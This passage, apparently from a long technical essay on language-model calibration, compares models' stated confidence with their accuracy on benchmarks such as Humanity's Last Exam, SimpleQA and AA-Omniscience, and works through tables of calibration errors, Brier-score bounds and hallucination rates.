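| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 0.192 | 0.238 | 261 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 0.604 | 0.598 | 706 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 0.782 | 0.768 | 709 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 0.874 | 0.875 | 238 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 0.941 | 0.896 | 252 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 0.996 | 0.990 | 731 |

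The averages barely changed, at 0.197 and 0.728, but three of the five reasoning models had fewer than 50 answers left. The best evidence comes from the two Claude Sonnet models, which rarely drew on the tables and still had much lower coefficients than most chat models. Reasoning may not be the only cause, since the chat models include older and smaller ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also hard to classify as a chat model, because it can reason at length before it answers, and its coefficient is close to those of the reasoning models.

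*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) also found a weak response to difficulty in the chat models Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, whose confidence varied less with question difficulty than people's does. Asking for the confidence first, and for the answer in a separate prompt, reduced overconfidence and made the models' confidence respond to difficulty more like people's.

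#### What is left for selection to explain

LifeEval rules out selection as the only cause of overconfidence on hard questions. Where the true probability was 9.6%, the models were overconfident by about 25 points on average. Some of that may be because, when the true probability is near zero, a stated probability has more room to be too high than too low.

HLE produces much larger gaps between confidence and accuracy. At a similar accuracy of 8.0%, o1 was overconfident by 85 points. o3 offers the most useful comparison because it took both tests. On LifeEval its mean confidence and mean score were both 54%, while on HLE it was overconfident by about 35 points. Selection could explain much of that difference, but so could wrong answer keys or o3's knowledge of the life tables. It also isn't obvious how hard HLE's questions are. On LifeEval a model can see that a range of 1 year is narrow,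 but an HLE chemistry question that rests on an exception to a familiar rule may look like an ordinary one.

### The "Dunning-Kruger" study

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill at a task to overestimate how well they do it. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026) tested for this effect in four models with extended reasoning switched on. Each model answered 1,500 questions from each of four benchmarks, for a total of 24,000 answers. The benchmarks were MMLU, ARC (school science), HellaSwag (choosing the sensible ending to a passage) and TriviaQA (open trivia questions).

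| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | 18.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 12.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | 27.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | 72.6 |

Ghosh and Panday conclude that weaker models are more overconfident. This pattern needs no special explanation. Three of the four models had an average confidence between 95% and 100%, so the least accurate of them had to be the most overconfident. Four models are also very few for a claim about models in general, and the most accurate one did not have the lowest calibration error.

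Some of the data look wrong. Kimi K2 scored 6.6% on HellaSwag, where guessing among the four endings would score 25%. A likely cause is that the software failed to extract many of its answers and counted them as wrong, which would greatly exaggerate its overconfidence. Claude Haiku's confidence has a reported standard deviation of 41.0, but with a mean of 86.0 on a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation can't exceed √(86 × 14), or about 35. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported standard deviation of 16.1 is more than twice its maximum of about 7. Ghosh and Panday cite the wide spread of Claude Haiku's confidence as a sign that it adjusts to difficulty, but the figure for that spread is impossible, so their conclusion is unsafe.

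Comparing one model's results across benchmarks avoids the problem with Kimi K2. Claude Haiku's accuracy was 92.6% on ARC and 45.9% on TriviaQA, but its mean confidence fell only from 93.7% to 88.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 60.3%, and its mean confidence was 99.9% on both. If these figures are sound, confidence can change very little with difficulty even in models that reason at length, which makes it less likely that the low coefficients on LifeEval hold generally.

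Questions filtered to be hard for existing models can become easier for later ones. HellaSwag selected its wrong endings to fool the language models of its day, but Gemini 2.5 Pro now gets 89.4% of the sampled questions right. Claude Haiku gets 82.9% right with a mean confidence of 74.0%, the only case of underconfidence in the study.

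## What Humanity's Last Exam shows

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, by HLE's organisers, reports results for eight models. DeepSeek R1 can't process images, so it answered only the questions without them.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 |
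| DeepSeek R1 | 8.5% | 73 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 |

Seven of the eight models had calibration errors above 70 points. Always stating 100% confidence would give an error of 97 points at GPT-4o's accuracy and 92 at o1's, so the earliest models were not far from that extreme. Claude 4 Sonnet and o1 had almost the same accuracy, but Claude's error was 8 points lower, which suggests it stated lower confidence.

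The last three models in the table came out after HLE's questions were public, and the paper lists them separately because their developers could have seen the questions. If some questions and answers had entered the training data, accuracy would rise, which would lower the calibration error of a model that was already very confident. Results on HLE's private questions would help check this, but Scale Labs does not publish any.

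### The leaderboard in late November 2026

The public leaderboard had 55 entries in late November 2026, ranked by accuracy. The top entry had an accuracy of 54.8% (± 1.9 points) and a calibration error of 39. The next two had accuracies of 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51. The one with the error of 51 is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Scale Labs listed it with the same figures in May, and with an accuracy of 45.9% and a calibration error of 50 in February. Shifts that small mean little, but a 31-point difference in calibration error between two models with nearly the same accuracy is far too large to be chance.

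In August 2025, GPT-5 led the leaderboard, where Scale Labs listed it at 25.3% accuracy with a calibration error of 50. Over the next 15 months, the highest accuracy more than doubled, while the top entry's calibration error fell by only 11 points. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest error in August 2025, at 34, but got only 20.3% of the questions right. By November 2026, only the second-ranked entry had a lower error than o3.

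Calibration figures are missing for some of the newer models. The leaderboard lists no calibration error for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, which ranks fourth with 46.1% accuracy, or for an entry with 30.1% accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, which covers only the 2,158 questions without images, reports accuracies of 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 5 but does not report calibration errors. Scale Labs' overview page also shows only accuracy for the newer HLE-Diamond, with a top score of 60.6%.

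The next table compares some leaderboard entries with two uninformative baselines, random confidence and constant 100% confidence, at the same accuracy. The model names come from earlier Scale Labs listings, except for Gemini 3 Pro, whose figures match a Scale Labs result reported elsewhere.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Random confidence | Always 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top entry | 54.8% | 39 | 29 | 45 |
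| Second entry | 46.5% | 20 | 29 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 29 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 29 | 56 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6% | 50 | 30 | 59 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 57 | 31 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 32 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 33 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 34 | 68 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 38 | 75 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24.4% | 67 | 39 | 76 |
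| o3 | 20.3% | 34 | 41 | 80 |

All 53 entries with a published calibration error do better than they would by always claiming 100% confidence, though Gemini 3.1 Pro does so by only about 3 points and the top entry by 6. Only three have a lower error than random confidence would give: the second entry, o3, and one with 19.2% accuracy and an error of 39.

For two of those three, the advantage may not be real. HLE's calculation appears to leave out the most confident bin, so a fair baseline should leave it out too. That lowers o3's baseline from 41 to 36, the figure Han and colleagues published, and the baseline of the entry at 19.2% from 42 to between 36 and 39. The second entry is the only one that clearly beats random confidence, because its baseline falls only to about 26, still well above its error of 20.

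### How much of the fall comes from accuracy

Most published HLE results leave out mean confidence, but adding a model's accuracy and calibration error gives a rough estimate of it. This works if the model is overconfident by a similar amount at every confidence level, because the calibration error is then close to the gap between mean confidence and accuracy.

The estimate can be tested on the four models whose mean confidence Han and colleagues did publish.

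| | Accuracy plus calibration error | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 91 | 93 |
| o3-mini | 93 | 96 |
| o4-mini | 75 | 77 |
| o3 | 54 | 55 |

The sums underestimate mean confidence by 1 to 3 points. A correctly calculated sum could never be below mean confidence, but this would be expected if HLE's calculation leaves out a bin. The sum can also overestimate mean confidence when a model's overconfidence varies a lot between confidence levels. Differences of 2 or 3 points between sums are therefore too small to interpret.

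The next table applies the estimate to successive models from three companies.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 57 | 95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97 |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 91 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34 | 54 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 81 |
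| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | 75 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83 |

Between Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, calibration error fell 37 points, from 88 to 51, with no sign of lower confidence. Accuracy rose 42 points, which is more than enough to explain the fall in error.

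Stated confidence fell in OpenAI's models, but not steadily. The sum dropped from 91 for o1 to 54 for o3, then rose to 75 for GPT-5 and 82 for GPT-5.4 Pro. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 Pro, the calibration error fell by 51 points, about 42 from higher accuracy and 9 from lower confidence. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, lower confidence accounts for a larger share of the drop, 16 of 39 points.

For Anthropic's models, calibration error fell by 37 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.7. Changes in accuracy account for 32 of those points and changes in confidence for 5, which is not much more than the uncertainty in the estimate. The comparison is imperfect because Opus models are larger and more expensive than Sonnet models of the same generation. OpenAI's Pro models likewise use more computing than its standard ones.

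The rest of the leaderboard fits the same explanation. The table below divides all 53 entries with a published calibration error into three groups by accuracy and gives each group's average.

| Accuracy | Entries | Mean accuracy | Mean calibration error | Mean sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 22 | 6% | 80 | 86 |
| 10% to 30% | 20 | 18% | 60 | 79 |
| Over 30% | 11 | 41% | 45 | 86 |

Accuracy is 35 points higher in the most accurate group than in the least accurate group, and calibration error is 35 points lower. Estimated confidence is about 86% in both. It is lower in the middle group, which includes o3 and several other entries with unusually low calibration errors. These averages provide no evidence that the most accurate models state lower confidence than the least accurate ones, though they weight every entry equally and some entries are versions of the same model.

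Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a lower calibration error. On the questions without images, the original DeepSeek R1 got 8.5% right, with a calibration error of 73. Scale Labs reports that an update released in May 2025 got 14.0% right, with an error of 78. The error grew because the model's estimated confidence rose from about 82% to 92%, more than its accuracy did.

Wrong answer keys make little difference to these estimates. The sum for Gemini 3 Pro was 96 on the original HLE and 97 on the corrected version described earlier. Missing confidence values are a greater concern. HLE's judge records them as 100%, so a model that often leaves out its confidence will seem more confident than it is.

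Accuracy's effect on calibration error also matters for safety rankings. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced a Risk Index that averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. One test measures miscalibration on HLE, while others measure whether a model gives in to pressure to state falsehoods and how well it resists attempts to bypass its safeguards. If the index uses calibration error as the HLE score, the fall from 88 to 51 in Google's models would lower their index by about 6 points, even though they seem as confident as before. Some of the apparent gain in safety would then come from greater knowledge.

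### OpenAI's o3 and its low error

In April 2025, Han and colleagues compared o3 on HLE with three other OpenAI models and with random confidence.

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration error | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 45 |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 39 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 36 |

The first three models did much worse than random confidence. o3 did 2 points better than random, a difference Han and colleagues did not consider significant. o1 gave most of its answers with high confidence, while o3's confidence was spread almost evenly between 0% and 100%. Random confidence is also spread evenly, so its error and o3's were bound to be similar unless o3's confidence was a good guide to which answers were right.

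The team saw no strong relation between confidence and accuracy on a calibration plot with ten bins. They also read some of o3's outputs and found no obvious pattern in when it gave low confidence. They concluded that o3's calibration error was lower because its average confidence was lower, which reduces the calibration error of any overconfident model on a hard test.

The published figures don't rule out a weak relation between o3's confidence and its accuracy. Its mean confidence was 55%, slightly further from its accuracy than the random mean of 50%. If its confidence had been spread as evenly as random numbers and unrelated to accuracy, its calibration error should have been about 4 points above the random baseline, but it was 2 points below. Either o3's confidence was less evenly spread than the description suggests, or its accuracy rose somewhat with confidence. A modest rise can be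 hard to see in a plot with ten points, especially when a few bins contain few answers.

Subtracting 40 points from each of o1's stated confidences would lower its calibration error from the low 80s to the low 40s, much the same effect as the change from o1 to o3. This wouldn't help a reader decide which of o1's answers to trust, because the answers would stay in the same order of confidence. Similarly, if the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro states about 97% confidence in almost every answer, halving each figure would bring its calibration error close to the lowest that chance allows.

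Lower percentages would still help someone who takes each one literally. When half of such answers are wrong, a stated 50% chance of being right is better than 97%. But the lower figure reflects knowledge about the test as a whole, and a developer could supply it by adjusting the numbers after the model has written them. The same adjustment would worsen calibration on easy arithmetic problems, where o3 got almost all the answers right and was already underconfident.

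### Figures that would show better self-knowledge

Accuracy and calibration error together can't show whether a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Two hypothetical models could both match Gemini 3.1 Pro's published figures even if only one of them were more confident when it was correct.

| | Same confidence every time | Confidence depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|
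| Stated confidence | 97% | 100% if right, 70% if wrong |
| Accuracy | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Calibration error | 51 | 51 |
| Mean confidence | 97% | 84% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.51 | 0.26 |

The first model's confidence doesn't help separate its right answers from its wrong ones, while the second model's separates them perfectly. On a leaderboard that lists only accuracy and calibration error, they would be tied. Real models are unlikely to match either extreme, but the example shows that these two figures don't determine how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Adding accuracy and calibration error to estimate mean confidence can also mislead, since the sum is 97 for both models but the second's mean confidence is only 84%.

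Three more figures for each entry would settle most of this:

- Mean confidence would show directly whether a lower calibration error came with lower confidence, without relying on the sum.
- AUROC would show whether right answers had higher confidence than wrong ones. Raising or lowering every confidence by the same amount does not change it.
- The Brier score would show whether the stated confidences, taken literally, are better than giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy.

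AUROC on HLE can be measured more precisely now that models have improved. GPT-4o got only 68 of the 2,500 questions right, so an AUROC of 0.75 would have had a 95% margin of error of about ±0.07. A model with 46% accuracy has more than 1,100 right answers, which reduces the margin to about ±0.02. If the models' replies were saved, AUROC could be calculated without running the models again, because the leaderboard's calibration errors already depend on a confidence and a mark for each answer.

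#### What the published errors imply about Brier scores

A reader who takes Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence percentages literally would do better to ignore them and assume the model's overall accuracy, 46.4%, for every answer. This is true however well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Assuming 46.4% throughout gives a Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, of 0.249, and lower is better. The model's own percentages score at least 0.26, because its calibration error is 51 points and a Brier score can't be lower than the square of that error (0.51²). The bound holds because, within each bin, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome is at least as large as the square of the mean difference.

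Of the 53 entries with a published calibration error, about 45 fail the same test, including GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro, Muse Spark and Gemini 3 Pro. The exceptions include the top two entries, GPT-5.4 Pro, o3, and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Passing doesn't show that a model beat the constant confidence, only that its calibration error doesn't rule this out. To have beaten it, the two Claude models would need to separate their right answers from their wrong ones almost perfectly.

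The second entry has the best chance of beating the constant-confidence baseline, which would score about 0.25. Its calibration error of 20 accounts for only 0.04 of its Brier score. If the model gave the same confidence for every answer, its Brier score would be about 0.29, worse than the baseline. If its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, its score would be clearly better than the baseline. The most promising calibration result on the leaderboard could therefore come from a model that reports lower confidence when it is likely to be wrong, or from one that states about 67% every time. The model might not be overconfident, since an error of 20 is also compatible with a mean confidence below its accuracy.

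#### Lower confidence after training

Even a model that tends to be more confident when it is right may not be recognising its own mistakes. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition* (September 2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained ten open-weight models (ones anyone can download) to predict their accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions before answering them. On questions close to those used in training, the predictions followed the models' true accuracy. In other subject areas, they instead followed how strongly a model favoured one answer over the others.

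Consistency is often a useful clue to whether an answer is right, but it fails when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. The models learned early in training to match their confidence to their consistency, and this carried over to new sets of questions. Learning to match confidence to accuracy took longer and carried over less to questions unlike the training material. Yax and colleagues therefore suggest that calibration training may not teach models to detect the mistakes they make confidently.

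That would be a serious limitation on HLE, where the screening favoured questions that models fail repeatedly. A model trained this way could lower its confidence on questions where its answers vary but remain very confident in its most persistent mistakes. Its calibration error and AUROC could both improve while those mistakes stayed as hard to spot as before. The experiment used multiple-choice questions and asked for a prediction in advance, so it doesn't show that the leading models on HLE behave like this. Running each HLE question several times would help test this. If wrong answers that a model repeats every time still get nearly as much confidence as right ones, its stated confidence probably reflects how consistent its answers are.

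## What short factual questions show

A wrong answer on HLE can come from faulty reasoning or a missing fact. SimpleQA questions, such as who won an obscure award, require little reasoning, so answering them depends mostly on whether the model remembers the fact.

Wei and colleagues (2024) found that all four OpenAI models were overconfident when asked to state their confidence, but o1-preview was roughly calibrated when confidence was measured by repeated sampling. The paper only plots these results, with 15 equal-width bins for stated confidence and 30 equal-size bins for repeated sampling, so later studies have no exact calibration error to compare with.

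Both results can hold for the same model. Suppose it gives its most common answer to a question in 40 of 100 runs, is right on about 40% of such questions, and states 80% confidence in that answer. How often it repeats the answer matches its accuracy, but its stated confidence is about 40 points too high. A developer who can pay for repeated runs could replace the 80% with 40%, while a user who sees a single reply has only the 80%.

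The good result for o1-preview may also be partly due to grouping answers by exact text, which counts the same date written in different formats as different answers. About a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates, and undercounting how often a model repeats a date makes an overconfident model look better calibrated.

### Calibration on SimpleQA since 2024

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested nine models on SimpleQA twice, first with the usual open-ended questions and then with multiple-choice versions, which offered the right answer and three wrong ones written by GPT-4o mini. The models stated their confidence both times. The table shows results for four of the nine.

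| | Accuracy, open | ECE, open | Accuracy, four options | ECE, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 45 | 73.4% | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20.4% | 61 | 65.4% | 17 |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.7% | 76 | 55.8% | 24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 75 | 47.4% | 32 |

Chhikara compares the fall in ECE to a finding from psychology, that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives to their first answer. But the two OpenAI models at the top of the table don't seem to have become much less confident. As on HLE, accuracy plus calibration error gives an estimate of mean confidence, and with ECE the sum is also an upper limit. For GPT-4o the sum was 80% without options and 77% with them, while accuracy rose by 38 points. The 80% is uncertain by a few points because GPT-4o left about 8% of the open questions unanswered. For GPT-4 Turbo the sum was 82% both times. The options made the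 questions easier, so accuracy rose towards the models' already high stated confidence.

On TriviaQA, an easier question set, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 89.7% to 95.6% when it was given answer options, but its ECE also rose, from 7.1 to 8.3 points. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated its confidence, but overconfidence can account for at most 4.4 points of that ECE, because the model got only 4.4% of the questions wrong. At least 3.9 points, nearly half, must come from underconfidence.

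Results for newer models are less clear-cut. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran five models 50 times on each question and measured ECE both ways. They used GPT-5.4 to group answers by meaning, which avoids the problem with date formats.

| | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, repeated sampling |
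|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 38 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 20 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 52 | 18 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 60 | 51 |
| Grok 4.20 (without reasoning) | 22.9% | 61 | 35 |

Claude Opus 4.6 is the best calibrated of the five models when confidence is measured by what the model states, but its error is about twice that of Gemini or GPT-5.4 when confidence is measured by repeated sampling. On average, Claude's most common answer came up in 84% of runs, although it was right on only 48% of questions. Claude therefore often repeats the same mistake, which its stated confidence partly reflects, averaging at most 69%. By contrast, GPT-5.4's answers vary a lot from run to run, with an average agreement of at most 53%, but its stated confidence appears to be around 85%.

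Wang and colleagues, like HLE's judge, entered a confidence of 100% when a reply had no readable percentage. This could exaggerate the errors for stated confidence.

Wang and colleagues also corrected a small bias in repeated sampling. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, one will usually lead by chance, and over 50 runs the leader's share averages about 56% instead of the true 50%. They therefore used 25 runs to pick the most common answer and the other 25 to measure its share. This lowered ECE on SimpleQA by only 1 to 2 points, so most of the overconfidence is real. On HLE, the corrected method still gave errors of 44 to 67 points for the same five models. Repeated sampling worked well for o1-preview on SimpleQA, but it doesn't generally give calibrated confidence on very hard questions.

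### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

Some of the measured overconfidence comes from faulty questions in SimpleQA. To estimate how many there are, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions. The grader rejected 56 of those answers. The researchers read the rejected answers and found that 15 were the grader's mistakes and 13 were the third person's. The remaining 28 questions, about 3% of the sample, were faulty. Some had more than one right answer. For example, one asked for the year in which a Canadian exhibition displayed John Lennon's Rolls-Royce, which it did in both 2014 and 2015.

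In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) made further corrections to the test. They cut it to 1,000 questions and tracked Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score as they did so. F1 is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions a model gets right and the percentage of its attempted questions that it gets right.

| Step | Questions left | F1 of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
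| Removing shared sources and near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Removing sources whose publishers restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balancing topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Resolving conflicts between sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Setting an acceptable range for each numerical answer | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Removing questions that three leading models all got right | 1,000 | 55.6 |

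The near-duplicates were a serious problem, since 119 of the original questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded. Near-duplicates also make the margin of error too narrow, because a model that can't answer one of these questions probably can't answer many of the others.

Between the fourth and fifth rows of the table, Haas and colleagues dropped 145 questions, 12% of those left, because the sources disagreed or the wording was ambiguous. That is four times OpenAI's estimate of 3%, but the two figures aren't quite comparable. When thinning out the set, the team had preferred questions that leading models got wrong, and questions with faulty answers are more likely to survive that kind of selection.

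The corrections raised Gemini's score by 4.4 points, and the removal of easy questions then lowered it by 2.8, so its final score is almost the same as its first. The corrections should reduce measured overconfidence and the removal should increase it, as in the revisions of HLE. The paper reports F1 but not calibration error, so the net effect on calibration is unknown. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 55.6 was the best score at publication, ahead of GPT-5.

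The research group Epoch AI runs the same 1,000 questions but reports plain accuracy. According to its *SimpleQA Verified*, it retired its earlier scores in August 2026 because models differed so much in how often they declined to answer. With only the question in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Epoch AI tried nine instructions on 12 models and chose one that calls the test "a guessing game" with no penalty for a wrong answer. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

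### Scoring abstention instead of confidence

Other tests let the model decline to answer instead of asking it for a percentage. They treat abstention as useful information about what the model knows, and score the model on whether it answers when it should. When it should answer depends on the scoring rule.

| Scoring rule | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 0% |
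| F1, for a model that scores 55.6 | 28% |
| 1 point for right, −1 for wrong, 0 for abstaining | 50% |
| 1 point for right, −9 for wrong, 0 for abstaining | 90% |

If a model attempts n of N questions and gets c right, its F1 is 2c/(N + n). One more attempt with a probability p of being right adds 2p to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score if p is greater than half the current F1. Wei and colleagues pointed out this weakness themselves and suggested a fixed penalty for wrong answers as the alternative.

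AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis, uses the third rule. The original version, described by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) in *AA-Omniscience*, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or dropped the ambiguous ones. The model being tested is instructed to answer only if it is confident and is told that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. A grading model then marks each reply right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. One question, about the energy content of coal coke, has a recorded answer of 24.8, so a reply of 25 is marked partly right and 28.0 is marked wrong.

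The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero at first, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. The test also has a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The denominator excludes correct answers. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a correct one, not what share of its answers are wrong.

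#### The rates in autumn 2026

The current version dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists hallucination rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 50% at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, also at maximum effort. Astra still had the second-highest accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

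The published accuracies, rates and net scores are enough to work out roughly how three of the leading models divided their replies.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

Of the three models, Claude Fable 5.1 has the most right answers and also the highest hallucination rate, at 69%. That rate could easily mislead a reader, because only 22% of the model's replies were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon gives fewer right answers but is wrong far less often.

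Greater knowledge can even raise the rate. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and declines 30, for a rate of 50%. Its successor correctly answers 20 of the questions that the first model declined, and its other responses are the same. The successor therefore has 60 right, 30 wrong and 10 declined, which raises the rate to 75% even though the number of mistakes is unchanged.

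Rates can also fall very quickly from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Declining more often can't fully explain the drop, because that alone would lower accuracy slightly. GPT-6 Astra must also have been able to answer more questions correctly or been better at declining the ones it would have got wrong. The 51% comes from an older version of the test than the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the two figures don't show that the rate rose again. The new version left out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores.

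#### The same confidence with different thresholds

Two models can have identical, perfectly calibrated confidence but very different hallucination rates. Suppose each model is given the same 1,000 questions and is 90% confident on 400, 50% confident on 300 and 10% confident on 300. One model answers only when its confidence is at least 80%, and the other only when its confidence is at least 40%.

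| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 360 | 510 |
| Wrong | 40 | 190 |
| Declined | 600 | 300 |
| Accuracy | 36% | 51% |
| Hallucination rate | 6% | 39% |
| Net score | 32 | 32 |

The bold model's hallucination rate is about six times the other model's, but both are equally good at judging their own answers. Their net scores are equal because the 300 extra answers, each with a 50% chance of being right, gain as many points as they lose. A third model that had the same confidence but always answered would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

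A badly calibrated model can also have a perfect rate. Model B in the opening section had a stated confidence of 99% on its right answers and 90% on its wrong ones, which made it overconfident by almost 63 points. If it answered only when its confidence was above 95%, it would never give a wrong answer. Model A was perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence was always 30%, so it could only answer everything or nothing, and its rate would be either 100% or 0%.

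A hallucination rate therefore depends on a model's discrimination, threshold and knowledge, and their effects can't be separated using the rate alone. Artificial Analysis reported that the lowest rate on the earlier version of the test, 1%, came from MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters. In the 2024 SimpleQA results, the same formula gives a rate of 21% for Claude 3 Haiku and 98% for GPT-4o, because Haiku declined three quarters of the questions and GPT-4o almost none. But when Haiku did answer, it was right only 21% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-4o.

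Models that get the same number of questions right can have very different hallucination rates. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave a matching description 38.8% of the time, but Llama's hallucination rate was 30.0% and Gemma's was 58.7%. These rates are shares of all questions; by Artificial Analysis' formula they would be 49% and 96%. If Llama differed from Gemma only in having a higher threshold for answering, it would have had fewer right answers. Since it had as many with far fewer attempts, it either was better at declining questions it would have got wrong or knew more to begin with.

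#### What else abstention tests need

Rerunning the same questions with an instruction to guess would show how well a model chose which ones to decline. The cautious model in the example should get 180 of its 600 declined questions right, or 30%, which is also its mean confidence on them. If it got 60% right, it would be declining many answers that were worth giving. Epoch AI's instruction already produces the guesses needed for this comparison.

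A scoring rule with a stated penalty tests whether a model can adjust its threshold for answering. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested 11 open models this way. With a confidence target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points and a right one gains 1, so a model that always abstains scores zero. Ten of the 11 models averaged less than zero, six of them by a clear margin. The study also scored a simple rule that answered or abstained based on the probability a model gave to its answer being true. That rule scored above zero for all 11. The models' probabilities contained useful information that their decisions to answer did not reflect, so a poor abstention score doesn't prove that a model lacks usable confidence estimates.

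Asking for a percentage as well creates a new problem, because models often report high confidence when they decline to answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), the prompt told 14 models to report a confidence of 0 if they had given no answer. They did so in 7% to 80% of their abstentions, depending on the model, with a median of 36%. When they didn't, most models wrote 1, the top of the scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 tended to write 0.95 to 0.98, which probably expressed confidence in the decision to abstain. If a grader counted those replies as wrong answers given with 95% confidence, a careful model would look badly overconfident.

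The study therefore measured calibration only on questions the models answered. This is the right choice, but it means each model's ECE comes from a different set of questions. A model can lower its ECE by declining the questions on which it would have been most overconfident. Reporting the share of declined questions beside the ECE would at least show when this might have happened.

### How web search changes the test

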